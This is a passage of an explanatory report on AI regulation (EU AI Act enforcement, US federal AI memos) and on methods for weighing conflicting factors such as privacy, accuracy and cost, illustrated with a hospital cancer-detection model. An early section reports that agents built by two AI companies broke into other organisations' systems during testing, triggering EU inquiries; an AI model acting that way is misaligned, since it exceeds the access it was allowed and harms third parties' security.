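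Standards could make words such as "appropriate" more precise, for instance by setting out how to measure robustness. They are less suited to deciding how many wrongful investigations a city may accept, since engineers have no special authority on that question. The amendments call for standards that cover both the AI Act and product-safety laws, so that a manufacturer can satisfy both by following the same standards. In some cases, a system that meets the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products will also count as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

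### The Commission's powers and its first test

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the models' providers, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes this authority as exclusive. The office can order access to a system, inspect business premises, copy records and make a company's promises legally binding. But its inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, which limits what they can see of a company that trains its models in California. If a city builds a benefits system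 on a company's model, the national authority still supervises that system.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to face the new powers, over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office had asked both companies for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the office had asked because the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the replies and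 could open formal investigations that month.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". It defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A company could argue that it intended to run a simulation and reached the real world by mistake.

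This argument would be strongest for a research model that nobody has sold, and weaker for one already on the market when it was tested, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could also argue that the incidents show poor risk management for models the company does sell. If the companies' reading prevails, the law will place few limits on a dangerous test until the company puts the model on sale, and the test may have harmed someone by then.

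### How the United States changed its list

US federal policy on government AI also sets duties by use, but its list of aims changed within 13 months. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which distinguished AI that affects safety from AI that affects people's rights. An agency that used AI to decide on benefits had to assess the system's effects on equity and fairness, look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and reduce any unlawful discrimination. If it could not reduce the discrimination, it had to stop using the system for that purpose.

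Memo M-25-21 replaced these rules in April 2025. It combined the two categories into "high-impact AI" and dropped equity as a separate requirement. Agencies still have to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, monitor them, train staff, keep people in control and offer a way to appeal. Most of the nine factors therefore still apply after the change of government, though equity does so mainly through compliance with civil-rights law.

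The AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended the change to NIST, calling for the institute to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change from its risk framework. The framework is voluntary, and NIST has not finished revising it. The effect will depend on the new wording, because NIST could delete the word "equity" but keep fairness as a characteristic. Meanwhile, NIST has published other guidance, including a draft on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025.

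The Trump administration's two main stated reasons for the change were that it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster with fewer restrictions, and that it wanted AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", in the words of a January 2025 executive order. An order that July gave the example of an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. Amsterdam's experience supports another argument for the change. Several measures of equity conflict, so an agency told to make a system equitable still has to choose one, and officials may choose the measure that suits their politics.

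The European Union gives the opposite reason for widening the permission to look for bias. Biased tools can keep certain groups from public services, so finding and correcting the bias is a "substantial public interest". Relying on civil-rights law alone also has a practical weakness, because a person whose claim a system wrongly refuses can't see the error rates for other groups and so may not know they have grounds to complain.

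The developer in the image generator example changed outputs to serve a social aim, whereas comparing a benefits system's error rates between groups measures accuracy in more detail without changing any output. In Amsterdam, this comparison also revealed bias against Dutch nationals. The administration's argument is therefore stronger against requiring equal outcomes than against measuring differences.

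### Does classification by intended use miss general-purpose systems?

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Critics object that this definition suits a fraud detector but not a chatbot, which people use for thousands of tasks its provider never listed. A caseworker could paste 200 benefit applications into a general chatbot and ask which look suspicious. The chatbot would do much the same job as Smart Check, although nobody had sold it as a high-risk system.

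The Act partly addresses this. An organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on the duties in Articles 9 to 15. The original provider must then supply documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use. The city would then be responsible for a model whose training data it cannot examine, and if the caseworker acted alone, the city might not know it was responsible.

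The separate rules for general-purpose models fill part of the gap. They apply whatever the intended use, and the strictest ones cover the most capable models. A model is presumed to be one of these if its training used more than a set amount of computing. The rules suit dangers that are present in every use of a model, such as an ability to break into computers. They are much less suited to finding out whether a chatbot treats benefit applicants fairly in one city, because that depends on what the caseworker asks and who applies. The most capable models must have adequate cybersecurity, but the Act sets no general robustness requirement for them like the one in Article 15 for high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both sets of rules.

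The new bans on intimate images take another approach. They cover systems that providers intend to produce such images, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. A provider cannot avoid the bans just by calling its product a general image editor.

Lawmakers could apply the same test to high-risk uses, so that a company whose chatbot readily ranks benefit claimants would have to prevent this or meet the high-risk duties. But almost every office task is a foreseeable use of a chatbot, so a broad test would make every general chatbot high-risk. A student's essay helper would then need the same evidence as a welfare system. The criticism is right about the gap, but it does not justify dropping classification by use. A narrower remedy would limit the right to refuse cooperation, so that a company that knowingly sells its chatbot to welfare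 offices must give them the information they need to test it.

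## Methods for choosing when factors conflict

Under the AI Act, providers must find an appropriate balance between its requirements, but the Act doesn't specify how. Several methods are available, most of them older than modern AI, and they can give different answers for the same system. One is used to rank hazards, another to compare products, and another to determine how much a company must spend on safety. The procedure in this table combines them, though no regulator prescribes it in this form. It starts after the team has used MITRE's four-step process to identify the main risks and must decide what to do about them.

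| Step | Question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the context of use | What decision does the output feed, who benefits, and who bears each risk? | A total hides the people who only lose |
| Look for a better design | Could more data, another method or a different routine remove the conflict? | The trade-off may be unnecessary |
| Set limits | What would be unacceptable whatever the benefit? | After the results are in, people tend to set limits that suit their favourite |
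| Compare the remaining options | What does each option gain and lose? | Several options may respect the limits |
| Name who decides | Who has the authority, and to whom do they answer? | The analysis cannot settle questions of value |
| Record the decision | What were the reasons, and what would reopen the question? | Systems, patients and attackers change |

### A hospital with three options

Suppose a British hospital wants a model that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Option A is an ordinary model trained on the hospital's records. The privacy officer objects that an attacker could find out whose records were used, so the developers build option B with differentially private training. Because private training learns rare cases poorly, B misses more cancers than A, especially in a minority group that supplied few of the records.

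The team then looks for a better design. Option C also uses private training, but on many more records, which other hospitals supply and prepare at considerable cost.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers per 1,000 patients who have the disease | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| Miss rate in the smaller group divided by that in the larger | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Privacy-attack score | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
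| Added cost | £0 | £0.2 million | £1.5 million |

The privacy-attack score is the chance that an attacker, shown one patient from the training data and one other patient, can tell which is which. An attacker guessing at random would score 0.5. The hospital expects to X-ray about 1,000 patients with lung cancer while the model is in use.

C nearly removes the conflict between privacy and accuracy, but it creates one with the budget, because the hospital could spend the £1.5 million on nurses instead.

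A better design can sometimes greatly reduce the trade-off between factors. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerous blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians made large changes in 3% of the same cases. The developers then gave the model information about changes in dose and penalized large ones during training. The rate fell to 8%, which removed most of the hazard but was still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Similarity to clinicians also does not establish that more patients would survive.

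### The Pareto frontier

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier. Moving from one option on the frontier to another improves one factor only by worsening another.

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital option D, which performs the same as C but costs £3 million. C dominates D, so the hospital can reject D without debating values. A, B and C are all on the frontier because A misses the fewest cancers, B has the best privacy, and C has better privacy than A and does better than B on missed cancers and equity.

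Dropping dominated options is uncontroversial, but it rarely narrows the choice much when there are many factors. If a coin toss decided which of two options was better on each factor, then with two factors, one option would be better on both half the time. With all nine of MITRE's factors, one option would be better on every factor only 1 time in 256 (2 × 0.5⁹).

The frontier also depends on what the team measures. If the hospital had not tested privacy, A would dominate both B and C, and the factors would not appear to conflict.

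Once the team has found the frontier, it can describe the choice in terms a hospital board can debate. Moving from A to C cuts the attack score from 0.70 to 0.53, but it costs £1.5 million and means five more missed cancers per 1,000 patients with the disease.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum turns all the factors into one score. The team rescales each measure so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up. With equal weights, the score is the average:

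| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ratio of miss rates | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Privacy | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Cost | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

A ranks first although its privacy is the worst of the three, because in a weighted sum, strength on one factor can offset weakness on any other. The result also depends on the weights, as the rankings of language models did. If the other measures share the remaining weight equally, C ranks first when privacy gets between about 33% and 82% of the total, and B ranks first when privacy gets more than that.

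Even equal weights imply a price for harm. Here, the gap between the worst and best options is 20 missed cancers on one measure and £1.5 million on another. Giving both gaps the same weight values each missed cancer at £75,000, although nobody at the hospital chose that figure.

That price changes if somebody adds option D, an offer that nobody would accept. The gap in cost grows to £3 million, so a missed cancer now counts as £150,000. C's cost score rises from 0 to 0.5, so C now beats A by 0.76 to 0.75. The hospital can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale before it sees the options, or by asking directly how much it would pay to prevent one missed cancer.

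Some balanced options can never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose one option scores 1 on safety and 0 on privacy, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. The third is on the frontier, because neither of the others matches it on both factors, and a cautious board might well prefer it. But if the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.45, while at least one of the other two scores 0.5 or more.

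Scores that people assign by judgement add further errors. The blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites an analysis by the decision researcher Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. When scores cluster this closely, one assessor's choice between a 3 and a 4 can change the ranking. Weighted sums work best when the team is choosing among many acceptable options and can defend the trade-offs that the weights imply.

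### Limits that no benefit can buy off

Suppose instead that the hospital sets two limits in advance. The smaller group's miss rate may be at most 1.5 times the larger group's, and the privacy-attack score may be at most 0.55. B breaks the first limit and A breaks the second, so only C remains, although A had the highest overall score.

Limits are appropriate for serious harms to people who do not share the benefit. For example, a former patient whose record leaks gains nothing from the money the hospital saved by choosing option A.

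Developers often need to set limits on competing measures, because they could otherwise meet one limit by sacrificing something else. In an example from Habli and colleagues, a satellite that detects wildfires must find 95% of the active fires in its images, locate them to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month, because otherwise it could find every fire by raising alarms everywhere.

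A system can meet a limit on the ratio of two groups' miss rates by missing more patients in the group with the lower rate. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients with cancer belong to the smaller group, and that B misses 26 of them and 54 of the other 800. B would meet the limit of 1.5 if it missed 16 more patients in the larger group, which would help nobody. The hospital should therefore also limit the miss rate within each group.

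Limits can also rule out every option. If the hospital allowed a ratio of at most 1.25, none of the three options would pass. That result is useful because the hospital then knows to keep designing or do without the model. But managers with a deadline will be tempted to raise the limit. A limit of 1.5 would also allow a ratio of 1.49 but rule out one of 1.51, although patients would hardly notice the difference.

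### Who may set the limits

Whoever sets the privacy limit more or less chooses the model. If the hospital had set the limit at 0.72 instead of 0.55, A would have passed, and it beats C on everything except privacy.

Developers can explain that a score of 0.55 means the attacker is right 55 times in 100, and whether a design can achieve it, but they have no special authority to decide whether patients should accept that score. Parliament and the courts set some limits through discrimination and data protection law. The hospital's board can reasonably set stricter ones because it answers for the care of patients. But the board also has to find the £1.5 million, which gives it a reason to prefer loose limits. Patients from the smaller group and people whose records are in the training data should therefore help set the limits, and the board should publish them before it sees any results. The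 supplier should not set them, since it profits if its product passes.

Limits like the satellite's false-alarm limit can also come from current practice. The hospital could require that the model miss no more cancers in either group than its radiologists do now. This limit is easy to defend to the public, but it preserves any unfairness in the radiologists' current work.

### Gross disproportion

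A hospital that has met fixed limits must still decide how much further to reduce risk. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects employers to go on reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The mine owner could leave the risk as it was only if there was "a gross disproportion between them".

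Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that British employers must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, an employer need not spend £1 million to save five people from bruised knees, but should spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

Choosing C instead of B costs the hospital £1.3 million and prevents 15 missed cancers, or about £87,000 each. If the hospital values preventing a missed cancer at £50,000, ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects C. Under the British rule, the hospital would have to choose C unless the extra cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and 1.7 times the benefit may well fall short of that.

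HSE gives no formula for "gross", but says that the larger the initial risk, the more the costs may exceed the benefits. In most cases inspectors compare the employer's measures with recognised good practice instead of doing a calculation. For a new technology, recognised good practice may not exist yet.

The rule also works alongside a fixed limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, refers to three regions of risk, one of which is unacceptable. HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of this framework.

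The rule is much less helpful when reducing one risk increases another. If the hospital applies it only to missed cancers, the rule favours A, which misses the fewest and adds no cost. If the hospital applies it to privacy, the sacrifice in moving from A to C includes five more missed cancers, but the court's scale was designed to weigh money, time and trouble. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* similarly acknowledges that HSE weighs only risks to people, although measures that protect them may conflict with protecting the environment. The nuclear industry must also meet a separate environmental test, which requires the "best available techniques". The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) sets out principles for applying the two tests.

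### Risk grids and Cox's proof

Many teams lack the numbers for such calculations and use a grid instead. They rate each risk's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and the matching cell is coloured green, yellow or red to show the risk's priority. MITRE's interviewers use a table of this kind.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the proof, defining the size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell of the matrix must be larger than every risk in a green one.

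Suppose a green cell and a red cell meet at a severity of 0.5, and both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1. A risk with a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.49 is green, and its size (probability times severity) is 0.47. A risk with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.51 is red, but its size is only 0.28. This happens wherever red and green share an edge, because lines of equal risk are curves that cut across the straight edges of the cells. Red and green cells therefore must not share an edge, so the grid needs at least one colour between them.

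A red cell also cannot be in the lowest-probability row or the lowest-severity column, because every cell there includes risks close to zero, which are smaller than many risks in green cells.

Cox also requires that a gradually growing risk pass through another colour between green and red, and that equal risks not be red in one cell and green in another. A three-by-three grid with three colours then has only one possible colouring. The lowest row and column are green, the cell where both ratings are high is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

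Even this grid ranks some smaller risks above larger ones. A risk with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.3 has a size of 0.27 and is green, while a risk that scores 0.35 on both has a size of only 0.12 and is yellow. Cox found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many organisations also colour their grids inconsistently. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers examined in one review contained illogically coloured grids, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

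The errors are worst when frequent problems are mild and severe ones are rare, as is common. Suppose that every risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two grid divides both at 0.5. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates as medium because its probability is above 0.5, but its size (probability times severity) is only 0.09. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates as low, but its size is 0.14. In this example, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so the team would do better choosing between them at random than using the grid.

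Glen Alleman, an engineer who worked on crewed spaceflight, objected in a comment on the blog post that probability and severity are ranges of possible values, so assessors can't simply multiply them. His programme defined each of the five levels on both scales in specific engineering terms, and a board reviewed every risk. The blogger agreed about the ranges but replied that the proof applies to the simple version, which many organisations use. Precise definitions make assessors more consistent, but they don't remove the errors from dividing a curve into boxes.

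A grid can still quickly separate trivial risks from serious ones at the start, but it is a poor way to choose between the hospital's options. If one likelihood band covers everything from 5% to 10%, all three options get the same rating for missed cancers, although B misses a third more than A. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, advises teams to stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and instead map how accidents could happen and check the most important safeguards.

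### How much evidence a use requires

Regulators of AI in medicine have concentrated instead on how thoroughly a developer should test a model. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about medicines. Under this guidance, a company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use. It then assesses the model's risk, plans and carries out tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

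The model's risk has two parts, model influence and decision consequence. DiMe, a professional society for digital medicine, summarises influence as the weight of the model's evidence relative to other evidence, and consequence as how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. Suppose a model decides which volunteers in a drug trial can go home without monitoring. Its influence is high if nobody checks the decision, and lower if volunteers also need a clear blood test to go home. The consequence of a wrong decision is the same in both cases. FDA expects more testing, oversight and documentation when the risk is higher.

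This is a sensible way to divide effort, but it does not resolve conflicts between factors. The hospital's three models would read the same X-rays for the same decisions, so they would have the same influence and consequence. Combining two ratings into one level can also reintroduce the errors of the risk grid.

FDA has since proposed a similar scheme for medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the scheme uses two scales, one for how independently a device acts and one for how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports both scales but wants FDA to refine them.

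Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, deals with trade-offs more directly in its guidance on AI. It asks organisations to identify competing interests, such as privacy and accuracy, look for technical ways to reduce the conflict, make somebody accountable for the final choice and document it. These steps resemble the procedure at the start of this section, but they do not determine how much loss of privacy is acceptable to avoid a missed cancer, so a hospital could follow them carefully and still make a choice that its patients find unacceptable.

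### An assurance case for several factors

The hospital also has to justify its choice to outsiders. Most assurance cases argue for a single property, usually safety. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for arguing more broadly that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Under this template, the use is acceptable if no affected group could "reasonably reject" the decision. Because somebody may always object, an objection counts only if it would persuade people who are looking for terms everyone can accept.

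The template adapts four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid unjustified harm, respect human autonomy and be just. The harm principle covers safety, security, privacy and discrimination. Transparency supports the other principles because people need information to check the argument.

The team first lists who benefits, who bears the risks that remain and whose autonomy the system limits. For option C, part of the result might look like this:

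| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the larger group | Earlier diagnosis | A missed cancer | They may not know that AI read the X-ray |
| Patients in the smaller group | Earlier diagnosis, but less often | A miss rate 1.3 times as high | The same |
| Patients elsewhere whose records trained the model | None | Exposure of their records | They may not have agreed to this use |
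| Radiologists | Less routine work | Blame for the model's mistakes | Pressure to accept its results |

The team then looks at the groups together. No group may bear only risk, people who bear risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation, and the system must not unduly limit anybody's autonomy. If the team cannot meet these conditions, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system. C passed both the hospital's limits but fails here because patients at other hospitals bear risk and gain nothing. The hospital could offer the model to those hospitals for their own patients, a remedy the team would not have found through the weighted sum or the limits.

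The next check is whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people discuss the remaining issues. They move back and forth between their judgements about particular problems, general principles and practical facts, adjusting the system until everyone can accept the result. The philosopher John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and they want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful participants from dominating.

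Habli and colleagues later made this template the top layer of a larger structure, the BIG argument. BIG stands for balanced (considering safety alongside other values), integrated (addressing social and technical questions together) and grounded (based on established safety engineering).

| Layer | What it argues | Example for option C |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | Every hospital that supplies records can use the model |
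| System | The whole system is safe enough, inside and outside its intended conditions | A radiologist also reads every X-ray |
| Model for a specific purpose | The model meets the safety requirements it receives from the system | It misses at most 70 cancers per 1,000 patients with the disease |
| General-purpose model, if there is one | Its dangerous abilities are absent or under control | The chatbot that explains results will not reveal patients' records |

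A reviewer should be able to trace a claim through all the layers. In the sepsis example, the danger that sudden dose changes pose to patients led to a system requirement, which led to the penalty in the model's training. The case should let a reviewer trace the penalty back to that danger.

So far, these templates rest mostly on argument. Porter and colleagues illustrate theirs with an imaginary taxi service and leave open how to measure psychological harm or lost privacy. Habli and colleagues use a different system for each part of the BIG argument instead of completing a single case, and they call for case studies of real systems.

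### Objections to assurance cases

Critics worry that a company writes its own safety case and chooses the evidence that supports it. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire, and other industries followed after disasters of their own. But a review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work.

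Supporters reply that a written argument gives critics something to challenge. Burr and Leslie argue in *Ethical Assurance* (2021) that outside scrutiny exposes gaps in the evidence, and that involving affected people helps to prevent "ethics washing", or using ethics for show. The strength of this reply depends on how much access critics get. The hospital could pay a second team to argue against option C and publish both arguments together. Without an assurance case, the hospital would still have the same bias, and there would be fewer written reasons to examine.

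The ratios can also look more precise than they are. If the hospital tests C on 200 patients with cancer from the smaller group and 800 from the larger one, a ratio of 1.3 means about 16 missed cancers in the first group and 49 in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.8 to 2.2 for C and 1.2 to 3.0 for B. Both intervals include the limit of 1.5, so the test does not establish that C is within the limit or that B exceeds it. The hospital would need roughly 15 times as many patients to show that a true ratio of 1.3 is below 1.5, far more than it will see while the model is in use.

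The hospital can still use the limit, but its assurance case should report the interval and explain why the board accepts the uncertainty. It could also pool its results with those of the other hospitals. Porter and colleagues suggest recording such uncertainty in the lists of benefits and risks so that the people who deliberate can consider it.

The third objection is that technical language can hide choices about values. In the sepsis model, a number called λ₂ sets how strongly training penalises sudden changes of dose. If λ₂ is too low, the model will recommend dangerous jumps, but if it is too high, the model may react too slowly when a patient's blood pressure collapses. A developer could treat λ₂ as an ordinary setting, although choosing its value means weighing one group of patients against another.

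An assurance case can make this choice explicit if it records how the number is used and who approved it. Porter and colleagues insist that their template is neither a checklist nor a procedure for a computer to run. But its standard is demanding, because seeking terms that everyone can accept may delay a system that would save lives, and the delay harms patients too. Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include people not yet born and the miners who extract minerals for the hardware, but leave the question open.

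### The record and what would reopen it

A useful record includes what the hospital gave up as well as what it chose. For C, it would show that the board rejected A for its privacy risk and B for its unequal miss rates, and accepted that C would cost £1.5 million and miss five more cancers than A per 1,000 patients with the disease. It would also name the person who made the decision and the people consulted, and include any objections.

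The record should also say which events would reopen the question:

- The miss rate in either group rises above its limit.
- A new attack on the model scores more than 0.55.
- The hospital buys new scanners or begins to serve a different population.
- A new design dominates C.
- One of the other hospitals withdraws its records.

The hospital needs someone watching for each event who has the authority to suspend the model. New evidence can also justify looser controls. HSE expects stronger protection when a hazard proves significantly greater than people thought, and accepts less when it proves smaller. If later tests showed that attackers could learn almost nothing useful from option A, the hospital would have good reason to reconsider it, since it is cheaper and misses fewer cancers.
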